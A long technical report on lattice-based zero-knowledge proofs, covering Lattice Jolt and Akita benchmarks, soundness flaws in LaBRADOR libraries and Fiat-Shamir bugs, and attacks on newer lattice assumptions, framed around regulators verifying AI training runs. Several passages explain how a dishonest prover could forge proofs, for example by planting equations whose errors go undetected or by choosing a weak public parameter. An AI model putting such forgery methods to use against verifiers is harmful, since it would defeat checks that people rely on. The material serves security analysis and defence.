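Dory already had a similar advantage. As a16z crypto explains, committing to a one-hot polynomial takes a number of curve additions proportional to the number of cycles, regardless of the number of zeros. Jolt's designers had built the system around one-hot vectors to suit elliptic curves, which made the later switch to lattices much easier. Some hash-based systems can also exploit small values. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* describes how Ben Diamond and Jim Posen changed the Ligero and Brakedown commitments so that the prover's work is roughly proportional to the number of bits in the committed values.

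### How much of the speedup comes from lattices

All of a16z crypto's speed figures are for a MacBook, in millions of RISC-V cycles per second:

| Version of Jolt | Processor only | With the GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curve-based, previous announcement | 0.7 | – |
| Curve-based, after further optimisation | Over 1 | About 4 |
| Lattice-based | Over 2 | Over 10 |

Part of the headline tenfold improvement, from 1 million cycles on the processor to 10 million on the GPU, comes from the change of hardware. Curve-based Jolt also rose from 1 to 4 million cycles when it moved to the GPU. The switch from curves to lattices gives a factor of about 2.5 on the GPU and about 2 on the processor. The developers had also spent much of the preceding six months rewriting Jolt from scratch, partly to make GPU versions easier to build. All these ratios are rough, since most of the figures are lower bounds.

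Even the factor of 2 to 2.5 comes mostly from giving up elliptic curves, which a hash-based commitment would also allow. Justin Thaler, who has led Jolt's development, expects the lattice version and a forthcoming hash-based version to prove 5 to 10 million cycles per second on a laptop processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026). LayerZero is building a hash-based version of Jolt Pro, its own prover for Zero, and expects it to be at least as fast as Akita (Chowdhary, *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, 2026).

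Lattices have a clearer advantage in proof size. LayerZero reports sizes of 65 to 80 KB for Akita's proofs, and a16z crypto reports under 100 KB for a complete Lattice Jolt proof, which also includes the sum-check messages. Thaler expects the hash-based version's proofs to be several hundred kilobytes. For other quantum-resistant zkVMs, a16z crypto cites sizes from just over 200 KB to 600 KB or more, though these systems do not all aim for the same level of security.

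According to the release post, Lattice Jolt's verifier is two to three times faster than the curve-based one, but neither firm's announcement gives a verification time in seconds. The manual includes the log of a sample run from November 2025, in which Jolt proves a computation of the 50th Fibonacci number. Proving took 2.6 seconds, and verification took at most 0.07 seconds. Fixed overhead lowers the proving rate for small programs. This one had only about a thousand cycles, and Jolt proved it at 400 cycles per second.

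### Memory and the cost of proving

Lattice Jolt needs about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, down from 300, according to a16z crypto. LayerZero describes the saving as roughly twofold, somewhat more than the factor of about 1.5 in a16z crypto's figures. The saving comes partly from smaller field elements, which take 16 bytes instead of 32.

At 200 bytes per cycle, a laptop with 64 GB of memory could hold a program of at most 320 million cycles. Proving it at 10 million cycles per second would take 32 seconds. A processor core that executes 4 billion instructions per second would finish the same program in 0.08 seconds.

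The prover in this example is 400 times slower than the program, whereas a16z crypto estimates the overhead of proving at roughly 10,000 times. The larger figure presumably counts total computing work, because the prover keeps many cores busy while the program runs on one. Four years earlier, a16z crypto's estimate was in the millions. At 10 million cycles per second, one laptop would still take about 30 billion years to prove the 10^25 operations of the EU's threshold.

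LayerZero emphasises that Akita can handle very long programs without recursive composition, in which the prover splits a program into parts, proves each part and then proves that those proofs are valid. Excluding the memory that holds the polynomial, Akita's memory use grows more slowly than the program's length. But the trace grows in proportion to the number of cycles, so a program of 10 billion cycles would need around 2 TB of memory at the current rate.

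### What "production-ready" rests on

The public version of Jolt does not yet support LayerZero's description of Akita as the first production-ready commitment of its kind. In March 2026, a16z warned in the code repository that Jolt was in alpha and not suitable for production. In late November, more than two months after the release, the manual was still titled *Jolt Alpha*. Dory was still the default commitment and the only one the standard developer kit supported. To run Akita, a developer had to download Jolt's source code and use its benchmarking commands. Akita also has a mode that splits the work into chunks, but the parameter files supplied for it covered only small test cases.

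Zero is the main planned user. The computers that produce its blocks use Jolt Pro to prove that they followed the network's rules, so that other computers don't have to repeat the work. Chowdhary gives 30 November 2026 as the scheduled launch date. Before that, the trading venue 21X and LayerZero tested a private version of Zero for a month and reported 10,000 order matches per second, according to NewsBTC's *21X and LayerZero Report 10,000 Onchain Order Matches Per Second in Pilot* (2026). This measures trading speed and is little evidence that Akita's proofs are secure. A public network with real money at stake would be a much harder test, but by early December Zero had hardly had time to provide one.

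Neither LayerZero's announcement nor a16z crypto's release post mentions an outside audit of Akita. Earlier experience with Jolt suggests that an audit would be worthwhile. Before publishing *A Technical Dive into Jolt*, zkSecurity examined an older, curve-based version of Jolt and found several significant bugs in its code.

LayerZero has formally verified one part of Jolt, meaning it proved mathematically that this part works as specified. According to Chowdhary, the verification covers 60 of 67 instructions in the step that expands RISC-V instructions into simpler ones. It rules out some ways to prove a false result, but it does not cover the lattice commitment.

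### What a valid Jolt proof guarantees

Jolt proves that the compiled program ran correctly. If the compiler made a mistake, the proof can be valid even though the program that ran differs from the one the developer wrote. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats such miscompilations as a threat to the guarantees of zkVMs in general. A regulator would have to read the training code and also check the compiled program, or at least trust the compiler.

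The prover can supply data that the verifier never sees, which Jolt's manual calls advice, and the program itself has to check that data. For example, if a program should test every record in a dataset but takes the number of records from the prover, the prover could report zero records, skip all the tests and still obtain a valid proof.

Jolt can also check such data against a commitment, but the verifier has to know where the commitment came from. If it accepts any commitment sent with the proof, the prover can choose any data. In the training example, the regulator would have to use the dataset commitment that the developer published before training started.

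Programs inside Jolt have no source of real randomness either. The built-in generator starts from a fixed constant, so its output is predictable, and the manual recommends passing in unpredictable values as public inputs. For a training run, the random seed should therefore be public, and the developer should not choose it.

### Developments since the release

The most serious news since September is Anthropic's announcement, on 30 November 2026, of new quantum algorithms for problems of the Module-SIS type. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that they do not break lattice-based cryptography. Thaler found that Lattice Jolt's estimated security is unchanged, because at practical sizes the new attack would take far longer than quantum attacks already known. But he also found that enlarging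 one of the problem's dimensions protects less against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected. If the attack improves, Jolt's developers might be able to respond by changing the parameters.

LayerZero had announced its hash-based prover one day earlier. One of its reasons for adding the prover was that a flaw in one commitment would not automatically affect the other. It released an open-source prototype but gave no date for using the prover on Zero. Thaler described a16z crypto's hash-based version as nearly complete. He wants users to have both options because cryptographic methods may need revision over time.

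In October 2026, Microsoft presented a competitor to Lattice Jolt called Magnetar, another quantum-resistant proof system for programs in standard languages. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) reports major speed gains, so LayerZero's September claim that Jolt was the fastest production-grade quantum-resistant zkVM may already be out of date.

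## Faulty implementations of LaBRADOR

LaBRADOR's security proof covers only software that meets all its conditions, and several public libraries break one of them. In *Soundness Failures in LaBRADOR Implementations from NTT-Friendly Rings*, written for zkSecurity, Raikos (2026) examined six libraries and found three unsound. The target is 128 bits of soundness, but Lazarus has 1 bit, condor-rs about 6 and icicle-labrador about 31. A fourth library, lattirust, leaves the parameters to the user, but an example in its repository would give only about 18 bits. The other two, lattice-dogs and lazer, do not have the flaw.

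Even 31 bits is far too few for a published proof, because a cheater can make the roughly two billion attempts needed in private. Raikos knows of no large deployment of any lattice-based proof system. The project page for Lazarus, lattice-complete's *A Framework of Lattice-based Zero-knowledge Arguments in Rust*, warns against using it in production, and Ingonyama's *icicle-labrador* carries a warning that nobody has audited it.

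### How a random weight can hide an error

LaBRADOR merges its equations using random weights, first into four combinations modulo q and then into one over the ring. If only one equation is off, by an error e, the verifier misses the error whenever that equation's random weight ω satisfies ω·e = 0.

Modulo a prime q, a nonzero error goes undetected only if its random weight ω is 0, which has probability 1/q. Lazarus uses q = 2^32, which is not prime. Suppose the error is 2^31. Multiplying it by any even weight gives 0 modulo 2^32 (for example, 6·2^31 = 3·2^32), while multiplying it by an odd weight gives 2^31, which the verifier notices. Half of all weights are even, so this error goes undetected in one combination with probability 1/2 and in all four with probability 1/16, which gives this stage 4 bits of soundness.

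Tests with random errors would hardly ever reveal the problem, because the product of a random error and a random weight is zero modulo 2^32 only about once in 250 million tries. A cheater can choose an error that makes a zero product more likely.

This mistake is easy to make because, as Raikos points out, the LaBRADOR paper never explicitly requires q to be prime, although its formula for the number of combinations (128/log₂ q, rounded up) assumes it. Nethermind's *Crate labrador*, the documentation for condor-rs, repeats the formula without saying that q must be prime. condor-rs uses q = 2^32 − 1, which equals 3·5·17·257·65,537. An error of q/3 vanishes modulo q when multiplied by a weight divisible by 3, so four combinations all miss it with probability 1/81.

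### How the ring splits into factors

A prime modulus is not enough for the ring stage, because X^d + 1 also factors. In the toy ring from the discussion of Hachi, with d = 4 and q = 101, the factors of X⁴ + 1 are X² − 10 and X² + 10. Dividing a ring element by each factor gives two remainders, which together determine the element. To multiply two elements, one can multiply their remainders separately. Each element therefore behaves like a pair of independent values, held in what Raikos calls slots. Each slot has 101², or 10,201, possible values.

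A cheater wants an error that is zero in every slot except one. Any weight that is zero in that slot hides the error, whatever the weight's other slots contain, and the chance of drawing such a weight here is 1 in 10,201.

Modulo 97, the same polynomial splits further:

X⁴ + 1 = (X − 33)(X + 33)(X − 47)(X + 47).

The remainder after dividing by X − 33 is the element's value at X = 33, so there are now four slots with only 97 possible values each. Suppose the error is 47 + 22X + 33X² + X³, which equals 91 at X = 33 and 0 at the other three roots. One weight in 97 hides this error, although the modulus is almost as large as before.

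LaBRADOR needs a ring that splits like the one modulo 101. Beullens and Seiler require X^64 + 1 to have exactly two irreducible factors, both of degree 32. Each slot then has q^32, or about 2^1024, possible values, which is why a single combination is enough. Two is the fewest factors possible, because X^64 + 1 is reducible modulo every prime.

Implementers often prefer rings that split completely because they allow faster multiplication. The number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the fast Fourier transform, quickly converts a polynomial's 64 coefficients into its values at the 64 roots of X^64 + 1. In this form, multiplying two ring elements takes 64 multiplications instead of 4,096. The ring supports the transform for a prime q if 128 divides q − 1. But each of the 64 values then has only q possibilities, so a ring combination modulo a 32-bit prime gives about 32 bits of soundness.

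### The four unsafe choices

Raikos calculated the soundness of both stages for each unsafe modulus:

| Library | Modulus q | Combinations modulo q | Combination in the ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lazarus | 2^32 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| condor-rs | 2^32 − 1 | About 6 bits | About 8 bits |
| lattirust (example) | 274,177 · 67,280,421,310,721 | About 36 bits | About 18 bits |
| icicle-labrador | Product of two 31-bit primes | About 93 bits | About 31 bits |

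A cheater can attack the weaker stage, so the lower figure in each row counts.

In Lazarus, the worst error for the ring stage is the polynomial whose 64 coefficients are all 2^31. Signs don't matter because 2^31 and −2^31 are equal modulo 2^32, so when this error is multiplied by a weight, every coefficient of the product is 2^31 times the sum of the weight's coefficients. The product is therefore zero whenever that sum is even.

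Ingonyama built icicle-labrador to demonstrate its library of fast NTT routines, and chose two primes that suit those routines. The ring splits completely modulo each prime. The code also treats the 62-bit product of the two primes, q, as a prime, so it makes only three combinations modulo q, each with about 31 bits of soundness.

The two factors in lattirust's example multiply to 2^64 + 1. The LaBRADOR paper uses this number as the modulus of the R1CS equations it proves, while the ring has a separate modulus q. Whoever wrote the example may have confused the two moduli.

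With the challenges in the LaBRADOR paper, the proof of knowledge soundness would fail completely in Lazarus's ring, a further problem that these bit counts leave out. LaBRADOR's extractor has to divide by the difference between two challenges, and an element of this ring has an inverse only if its coefficients add up to an odd number. All the challenges in the paper have odd sums, because exactly 31 of their coefficients are ±1 and the rest are even. The difference between any two of them therefore has an even sum and no inverse.

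### From a missed error to a forged proof

Forging a proof is harder than the bit counts alone would imply, because the witness must also be short. An error confined to one slot usually has large coefficients, as 47 + 22X + 33X² + X³ does modulo 97, so altering one slot of the witness directly usually makes it too long to pass the norm check.

Raikos sketches a way around this that puts the large numbers in the equations, whose coefficients can be any size. Suppose one equation multiplies a secret value by the polynomial whose coefficients are all 2^31. Raising the secret by 1 then changes the result by exactly the error that Lazarus misses half the time, while the witness stays short. Few ordinary statements would contain such an equation, but a developer who writes the equations for its own training run could plant one. A regulator would therefore do better to generate the equations itself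 from the training program.

### The remedy, and whether anyone has applied it

Implementers can still use the NTT to multiply, provided the protocol itself uses the ring with two large factors. Raikos recommends a paper by Chung and colleagues on fast multiplication in rings that do not support the transform. The program computes the exact product using one or more NTT-friendly primes whose product is large enough to prevent wraparound, then reduces the result modulo q. For q near 2^32, the coefficients of the exact product are at most about 2^68 in size, so three 31-bit primes are enough. Nguyen and Seiler's Greyhound program multiplies in a similar way.

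Repeating the ring combination five times would also bring that stage of icicle-labrador above 128 bits. But each slot of its ring has only about 2^31 possible values, while LaBRADOR has more than 2^128 challenges, so many pairs of challenges must agree in some slot. The extractor cannot divide by the difference between two such challenges.

There is little sign that the implementations have been repaired. In mid-June 2026, Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, listed Lazarus as last changed on 18 April, twelve days before the review appeared. In late May, Ingonyama's list of repositories showed icicle-labrador as last updated in November 2025. It is unclear whether Nethermind has changed condor-rs.

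### Soundness bugs in other proof systems

Curve-based and hash-based systems have had equally serious bugs, some of them in software that protects large sums of money. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes one type of Fiat–Shamir flaw in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Jolt was curve-based at the time, while Nexus and Cairo-M use hash-based STARKs. Each system computed a random challenge without first hashing some value that the verifier's equations depended on, so a cheater could choose that value after seeing the challenge.

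In the sum-check example with the true total of 16, the honest first polynomial is 5 + 6x. To save space, the prover can send only the constant term, and the verifier derives the other coefficient from the claimed total. Suppose a cheater sends 15 and gets the challenge 10. If the hash does not cover the total, the cheater can then claim that the total is 35. The verifier derives the polynomial 15 + 5x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 35 as required. At 10 it equals 65, as does the honest polynomial, so the cheater can answer all later questions truthfully.

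OtterSec used such flaws to prove impossible statements, including a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each fix took only a line or two of code. Four of the six teams fixed their code within a week of the report, while Ceno's team took about four months.

OtterSec partly blames academic papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to work out what to hash. *LaBRADOR* similarly leaves its condition on q unstated. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger et al., 2024), a study of 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems, had already traced the Frozen Heart bugs, an earlier family of Fiat–Shamir bugs, to incomplete descriptions in the original papers.

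Fixing one such bug does not rule out others. zkSecurity's *Improving the Security of the Jolt zkVM* describes an early version of Jolt that accepted any output, because a polynomial meant to select the output was zero everywhere. After a16z had fixed this bug and the one OtterSec found, Kim's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* (2026) reported a missing equality check. Kim's test program returned its input, 1,333,337, but the verifier accepted a proof that it had returned 1,333,338. a16z fixed that too. None of these bugs was in the polynomial commitment, so replacing elliptic curves with lattices would not have prevented them.

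The hash-based proof system of Starknet, a blockchain with about $400 million in user assets, had a similar flaw in June 2026. Sun (2026) explains in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that StarkWare's developers left one value out of the Fiat–Shamir hash when they reorganised the verifier's code. zkSecurity had audited the code about eleven months earlier, before the flaw existed. An AI system found the flaw and forged a proof that the verifiers accepted, and StarkWare then fixed the code. Starknet's users were safe because only an authorised prover could have exploited the flaw. Checks on AI training would lack this protection because the prover is the party being checked.

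Other bugs come from missing equations. Cantina, a security firm, describes a flaw in the division check of Polygon's zkEVM, a system for proving Ethereum transactions. The check required the remainder to be smaller than the number being divided instead of smaller than the divisor, so a prover could claim that 101 divided by 10 is 9 with remainder 11. In RISC Zero, a hash-based zkVM, an instruction that read the same register twice could receive two different values.

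Attackers have also exploited such weaknesses. Rekt News' *Default Settings* describes an early 2026 attack on FoomCash, whose developers had misconfigured the verifier for Groth16, a curve-based proof system.

### What is specific to lattices

Random checks can fail because nonzero values cancel, and this problem is not unique to lattices. Halborn audited the Soqucoin blockchain and found that its developers had tried to build a field from the polynomial x^128 + x^7 + 1, which lacks the x² and x terms of the standard polynomial. The shorter polynomial has factors, so nonzero elements could multiply to zero, which made forgery possible. The developers fixed the error within days.

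zkSecurity also reports a one-character mistake in Inferno, a program that implements a proof system called Limbo. The program should have weighted the errors by successive powers of a random number, but it squared the previous weight each time. In its field, 64 squarings lead back to the starting number, so two equal errors 64 multiplications apart always cancel.

In both cases, programmers failed to implement a proper field. LaBRADOR's ring contains nonzero elements that multiply to zero even when the software is correct, so its soundness depends on the size of the ring's factors, which is hard to infer from the size of q alone.

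Programmers can therefore go wrong by carrying over habits from hash-based systems. The two primes in icicle-labrador, BabyBear and KoalaBear, are popular in hash-based provers because they support fast transforms. Those provers draw their random weights from a field, usually an extension of the small prime field, so the factors of X^64 + 1 do not matter. Hachi is less exposed to this mistake than LaBRADOR because it moves its sum-checks into an extension field, though it still draws some challenges from the ring.

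Unsafe rings are easy to detect, because anyone who knows q and d can factor both the modulus and X^d + 1 on a laptop within seconds. Finding a value missing from a Fiat–Shamir hash is harder because it requires a careful reading of the whole verifier.

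## Newer lattice assumptions and the attacks on them

The random matrix in an Ajtai commitment is as wide as the committed vector, which makes it slow for a verifier to process. Greyhound and Hachi reduce the verifier's work to roughly the square root of the number of committed values, but for the 10^25 values of the training example, that is still about three trillion.

Since 2022, cryptographers have tried two ways to make verification much faster. Some publish short vectors, called hints, that help the prover build a small proof. Others replace the random matrix with a structured one. Both methods need new assumptions, and one of those assumptions is almost certainly false.

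### Hints and k-R-ISIS

*Lattice-Based SNARKs* (Albrecht, Cini and colleagues, 2022) presents a SNARK that anyone can verify quickly after some preprocessing. The design adapts proofs that use pairings, a special operation on elliptic curves.

Cini, Lai and Malavolta (2023), in *Lattice-based Succinct Arguments from Vanishing Polynomials*, use a version with a single random ring element v. In simplified form, the public parameters contain v, a random vector a, and a short vector uᵢ for every power of v from v^−m to v^m, except v⁰ = 1:

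⟨a, uᵢ⟩ = vⁱ (mod q).

The k-R-ISIS assumption (k-ring inhomogeneous SIS) is that nobody can use these short vectors, called hints, to find a short vector u for the missing power, satisfying ⟨a, u⟩ = 1.

To commit to the vector (2, 3), the prover publishes c = 2v + 3v². Suppose the verifier wants to know the dot product with (1, 4), which is 14. It multiplies c by v⁻¹ + 4v⁻²:

(v⁻¹ + 4v⁻²)(2v + 3v²) = 14 + 3v + 8v⁻¹.

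The constant term is the dot product. The prover sends u = 3u₁ + 8u₋₁, and the verifier checks that u is short and that ⟨a, u⟩ equals the product minus 14. The proof is one short vector, however long the committed vector is. If the prover could also open c to 13 or 15, the difference between its two proofs would be a short vector for 1 or −1, which the k-R-ISIS assumption rules out.

Computing the hints requires a trapdoor for *a*, which is a secret that makes short solutions easy to find. The same trapdoor yields a short vector for 1, so whoever keeps it can forge proofs, and users have to trust the setup. The hints are also large. Wee and Wu calculate in *Lattice-Based Functional Commitments* that, for quadratic equations, the public parameters of the 2022 scheme grow with the fourth power of the number of inputs.

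Albrecht and colleagues proved that some versions of k-R-ISIS are as hard as SIS over the ring, but they did not prove this for the version their SNARK needs. For a similar reason, *SIS with Hints Zoo*, an online catalogue of such assumptions, does not label k-R-ISIS as standard.

### The knowledge version

The k-R-ISIS assumption makes the commitment binding, but a proof about training also needs knowledge soundness. Gentry and Wichs ruled out the usual kind of security proof for a SNARK unless it uses an idealised model, such as the random oracle, or an assumption that nobody can test directly, and Albrecht and colleagues chose an untestable assumption.

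In the knowledge version of k-R-ISIS, A is a random matrix, d is a random vector, and the hints satisfy A·uᵢ = d·vⁱ. The prover has to produce a value c and a short vector u with

A·u = d·c (mod q).

A random short u almost never works, because A·u is almost never a multiple of d. Combining the hints with small coefficients xᵢ gives a valid pair, u = Σ xᵢuᵢ and c = Σ xᵢvⁱ. The assumption is that this is the only way to produce a valid pair, so anyone who produces one must know small xᵢ that generate it.

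Such an assumption is hard to refute. Anyone can check a claimed solution to SIS, but an attacker who produces a valid pair must also show that they do not know the xᵢ.

### BASIS and Power-BASIS

BASIS (basis-augmented SIS), which Wee and Wu had introduced in an earlier paper, uses a different hint. The commitment to the entries f₁, f₂, … is a single vector t. To open the entry fᵢ, the prover sends a short vector sᵢ with

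t = fᵢ·e + Wᵢ·A·sᵢ (mod q),

where e is a fixed vector and A and the Wᵢ are public matrices. The prover needs one t that satisfies all these equations at once. The hint is a trapdoor for the whole system, which makes such a t easy to find. The assumption is that SIS stays hard for A alone. The hint does not obviously give away a solution, because its holder cannot choose t. Two different openings of the same entry with the same t would give a short x with A·x = 0, but each use of the trapdoor leads to a new t.

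Power-BASIS replaces the independent matrices Wᵢ with powers of a single matrix W, or of a single ring element w in the ring version. *Lattice-Based Polynomial Commitments* (Fenzi, Moghaddas and Nguyen, 2023) uses this structure to prove polynomial evaluations by repeatedly folding the committed vector into a shorter one.

### Vanishing SIS

Vanishing SIS (vSIS), which Cini and colleagues introduced, needs no hints. Given a random v, the attacker has to find a nonzero polynomial with small coefficients that vanishes at v:

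p₁v + p₂v² + … + p_m·v^m = 0 (mod q).

This is SIS with the structured row (v, v², …, v^m) in place of a random matrix. The commitment is again c = Σ xᵢvⁱ, but the public parameters shrink to the single value v, which anyone can derive from a hash.

The structure also gives the verifier a shortcut. The table 1, v, v², v³ encodes the multilinear polynomial

(1 − x + x·v²)(1 − y + y·v),

so the verifier can compute its value at any point from two factors, without going through the table. For a table with 2^30 entries, it needs 30 factors.

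### Which assumptions imply which

If k-R-ISIS is hard, so is vSIS. A short polynomial that vanishes at v gives a small multiple of one power of v as a combination of the others, and the same combination of hints gives a short vector for the missing power. Cini and colleagues prove the converse only under the knowledge assumption.

The relation between k-R-ISIS and BASIS is less clear. According to Wee and Wu, a matrix version of k-R-ISIS implies the structured form of BASIS that they use. This form in turn implies a still weaker assumption, ℓ-succinct SIS, in which a random matrix replaces the structured part. But *Vanishing Short Integer Solution, Revisited* (Jyrkinen and Lai, 2025) lists BASIS as stronger than k-R-ISIS, and k-R-ISIS as stronger than vSIS. The two rankings may refer to different versions of the problems.

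### How the knowledge assumption failed

In 2023, Wee and Wu found another way to produce valid pairs. They treat u and the digits of c as one long vector, so a valid pair is a short solution of a linear system. Each hint supplies one such solution. With enough independent short solutions, an attacker can turn any long solution into a short one.

A toy version has the single equation x + 2y = 0 (mod 5) and the hints (3, 1) and (1, −3). The attacker starts from any long solution, such as (11, 2), and writes it in terms of the hints:

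(11, 2) = 3.5·(3, 1) + 0.5·(1, −3).

Subtracting 3·(3, 1) leaves (2, −1). This is a short solution, but it is half of one hint plus half of the other, and no whole-number combination of the two gives it. Attackers have no such shortcut with pairings, so the translation from pairings to lattices introduced this weakness.

Wee and Wu point out a gap in this argument. A scheme for long inputs publishes more hints than the combined vector has entries, so a different combination of hints might still give the attacker's solution. If the toy example also had the hint (1, 2), then (2, −1) would be (3, 1) − (1, 2).

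One attack applies to a commitment modelled on a 2022 scheme. The attacker picks a matrix M with small entries and a short target y, then produces a commitment with a valid opening for the claim M·x = y. An extractor that recovered a short x from this attacker would solve SIS with a nonzero target, so no such extractor exists if that problem is hard.

The attack has two limitations. It assumes without proof that the hints are independent enough, and it targets a version with integer matrices, whereas the original assumption uses polynomial rings. But Martin Albrecht, one of the original designers, implemented and confirmed the attack, and published the code under the title *Knowledge K-M-ISIS is false*. (K-M-ISIS is the module version of the same assumption.)

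Wee and Wu also attacked their own new commitment for quadratic polynomials. They showed how to make a commitment with valid openings for both x₁² = 0 and x₁x₂ = 1, although no numbers modulo a prime satisfy both equations. The commitment can still be binding, because each polynomial opens to only one value. But a proof system that accepted these openings as evidence that a witness exists would accept a false statement.

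At least four constructions lost their argument for knowledge soundness:

- the 2022 SNARK
- the version of Cini, Lai and Malavolta's system with a trusted setup
- Orbweaver, by Fisch, Liu and Vesely
- a commitment scheme by Balbás and colleagues for proving the outputs of circuits

Wee and Wu did not forge proofs in any of them, and they consider it plausible that the commitments are still binding. Cini, Lai and Malavolta also have a version with a transparent setup that the attack does not affect. It relies on vSIS and the random oracle model.

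### A quantum attack on a different assumption

Debris-Alazard, Fallahpour and Stehlé (2024) refuted another knowledge assumption, this one about the learning with errors problem (LWE), in *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs*. An LWE sample is a vector b = A·s + e, where s is secret and the entries of e are small. Such vectors are extremely rare, so choosing s and e first seems to be the only way to make one.

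In several SNARKs, the setup publishes encrypted values, and the prover combines them into a new ciphertext. The security argument assumes that anyone who makes a valid ciphertext knows how the published values were combined to produce it.

A quantum computer can make a valid b without knowing s:

1. It prepares a superposition of all choices of s and e, with each s stored next to its b.
2. For each entry of b, it applies an operation that gives either the correct entry of A·s or no answer, but never a wrong one.
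3. From enough correct entries, it calculates s by linear algebra, still in superposition, and subtracts it from the stored copy.
4. It measures b.

The third step erases every trace of the secret s, so the computer ends up with only a random valid sample. If LWE is hard, nobody can recover s from the run.

An earlier algorithm from 2022 followed the same plan, but its running time grew with the modulus, and it almost never worked for the usual distribution of errors. Debris-Alazard and colleagues improved the operation in the second step and gave negative errors a minus sign in the superposition. The sign disappears when the computer measures b, but it raises the chance of an answer for each entry to about 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of an error.

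The result invalidates the security analyses of six SNARK constructions published between 2018 and 2023. Some of these produce proofs of only a few kilobytes, but they need tens of gigabytes of public parameters, and only the holder of a secret key can verify the proofs. The algorithm does not forge proofs for any of the six, and Debris-Alazard and colleagues mention another way to analyse some of the constructions.

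Neither attack applies to LaBRADOR, Greyhound or Hachi, because their extractors rewind the prover and need no knowledge assumption.

### Back to Module-SIS

Fenzi and colleagues had already avoided the knowledge assumption by working in the random oracle model. Their proofs were 17 MB for 2^20 R1CS constraints, one-fifteenth the size of those from the 2022 SNARK. But their scheme still relied on the Power-BASIS assumption and a trusted setup, and both the public parameters and the time to commit grew with the square of the polynomial's length.

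They had also shown that Power-BASIS follows from Module-SIS when there are only two entries. *SLAP* (Albrecht, Fenzi and colleagues, 2024) builds on this result by committing to two entries at a time, then to pairs of those commitments, and so on up a binary tree. A vector of 2^20 entries needs 20 levels, each with its own small hint. The paper also proves that having all these hints at once does not help an attacker, so the whole scheme rests on Module-SIS. The public parameters grow only with the number of levels (up to small factors), but the scheme still needs a trusted setup and its proofs are far larger.

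*Polynomial Commitments from Lattices* (Cini, Malavolta and colleagues, CRYPTO 2024) removed the trusted setup as well. It also uses a tree, but each node is an ordinary Ajtai commitment to the digits of the nodes below it, so there are no hints. Every node uses the same small random matrix, so the verifier never has to read a wide one.

To prove an evaluation, the prover sends the digits just below the top of the tree, and the verifier replies with random zeros and ones that determine how to add up the subtrees. Because Ajtai commitments can be added, the result is a valid tree with one level fewer. The prover and verifier repeat this until what is left is small enough for the prover to send. Each step increases the norm of the vectors, so the modulus has to grow roughly with the square of the polynomial's length.

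The version with the smallest proofs gives up some of the asymptotic efficiency. Its proof size and verification time grow with the cube root of the polynomial's length. Cini and colleagues compare it with the two earlier schemes, and Greyhound's result is added here:

| Scheme | Assumption | Setup | Proof for 2^20 coefficients | Proof for 2^30 coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fenzi and colleagues | Power-BASIS | Trusted | 3.4 MB | 8.3 MB |
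| SLAP | Module-SIS | Trusted | 36.5 MB | 767 MB |
| Cini and colleagues (2024) | Module-SIS | Transparent | 501 KB | 5.17 MB |
| Greyhound | Module-SIS | Transparent | – | 53 KB |

SLAP's return to Module-SIS made proofs for 2^30 coefficients about 90 times larger. Greyhound shows that Module-SIS does not require such large proofs, although Greyhound's verifier is slower in theory. The table's comparison somewhat favors Greyhound, because the other three figures allow for a cheating prover who computes 2^64 hashes. With Greyhound's error bound of about 2^-114, the same allowance would leave only about 50 bits of soundness.

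Serval's proofs are 85 times smaller than SLAP's, so these figures imply a size of about 430 KB for 2^20 coefficients. Greyhound's proofs are several times smaller than that, even for much longer polynomials.

### The evidence for vanishing SIS

Designers still use vSIS because it allows faster verification than existing Module-SIS schemes with small proofs. Grand Danois relies on vSIS, and Jyrkinen and Lai list *RoK, Paper, SISsors*, a 2024 toolkit for succinct arguments, among the assumption's practical applications.

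For polynomials of degree 1, vSIS is essentially the NTRU problem, which dates from 1996 and underlies the Falcon signature scheme. *Vanishing Short Integer Solution* (Jyrkinen, 2024) extends an existing hardness proof for NTRU to higher degrees. Jyrkinen and Lai, who presented the result at the PKC conference in 2025, prove that for certain parameters, vSIS is at least as hard as finding short elements in certain ideals of the ring. An ideal is a set like the multiples of 7 among the integers.

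An example with integers illustrates the proof. To find a small multiple of 7 with q = 1,000, we divide 1,000 by 7 and round to get v = 143. The polynomial 7X − 1 has small coefficients and is zero at v modulo q, since 7·143 − 1 = 1,000. Its leading coefficient, 7, is the small multiple. This is easy for integers, but finding a short element of an ideal in a large polynomial ring can be hard.

This proof gives only limited support to the schemes that use vSIS. It covers only polynomials of constant degree, but committing to a long witness requires a polynomial whose degree grows with the length of the witness. It also uses the modulus q^d for degree d. With q near 2^32 and a degree of a million, this modulus would be about 32 million bits long. The proof also covers only the hardest choices of v, while a real scheme uses a random one. Jyrkinen and Lai call the restriction to constant degree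 the most important open problem.

Assumptions with hints have also gained some support. Albrecht, Lai and Postlethwaite (2026), in *Hardness of hinted ISIS from the space-time hardness of lattice problems*, show that an efficient algorithm for finding solutions only slightly longer than the hints would yield one for finding slightly shorter ones. The second algorithm would take exponential time but little memory, a combination researchers had already conjectured impossible for comparable lattice problems.

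Some values of v are unsafe for vSIS. For example, if v = 5, the polynomial 5X − X² has small coefficients and vanishes at v. A random v is very unlikely to be this small, but there are less obvious weak cases. In *On the Hardness of some Vandermonde Knapsack problems*, Das and Mukherjee (2026) mainly attack a related problem, the partial Vandermonde knapsack. By combining their method with a 2024 attack, they show that a much larger fraction of that problem's keys are weak than previously known. They also extend the attack to vSIS commitments over the integers and find weak instances for some parameters.

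This does not directly affect Grand Danois or the scheme of Cini, Lai and Malavolta, which work in polynomial rings. Akita relies on Module-SIS, so Lattice Jolt does not depend on vSIS. But the attack on the knapsack problem does work in power-of-two rings, which lattice proof systems commonly use, and someone may find a way to extend it to vSIS in those rings. Even rare weak keys would matter, because a developer who could choose the phrase from which everyone derives v could try many phrases until one gave a weak v.

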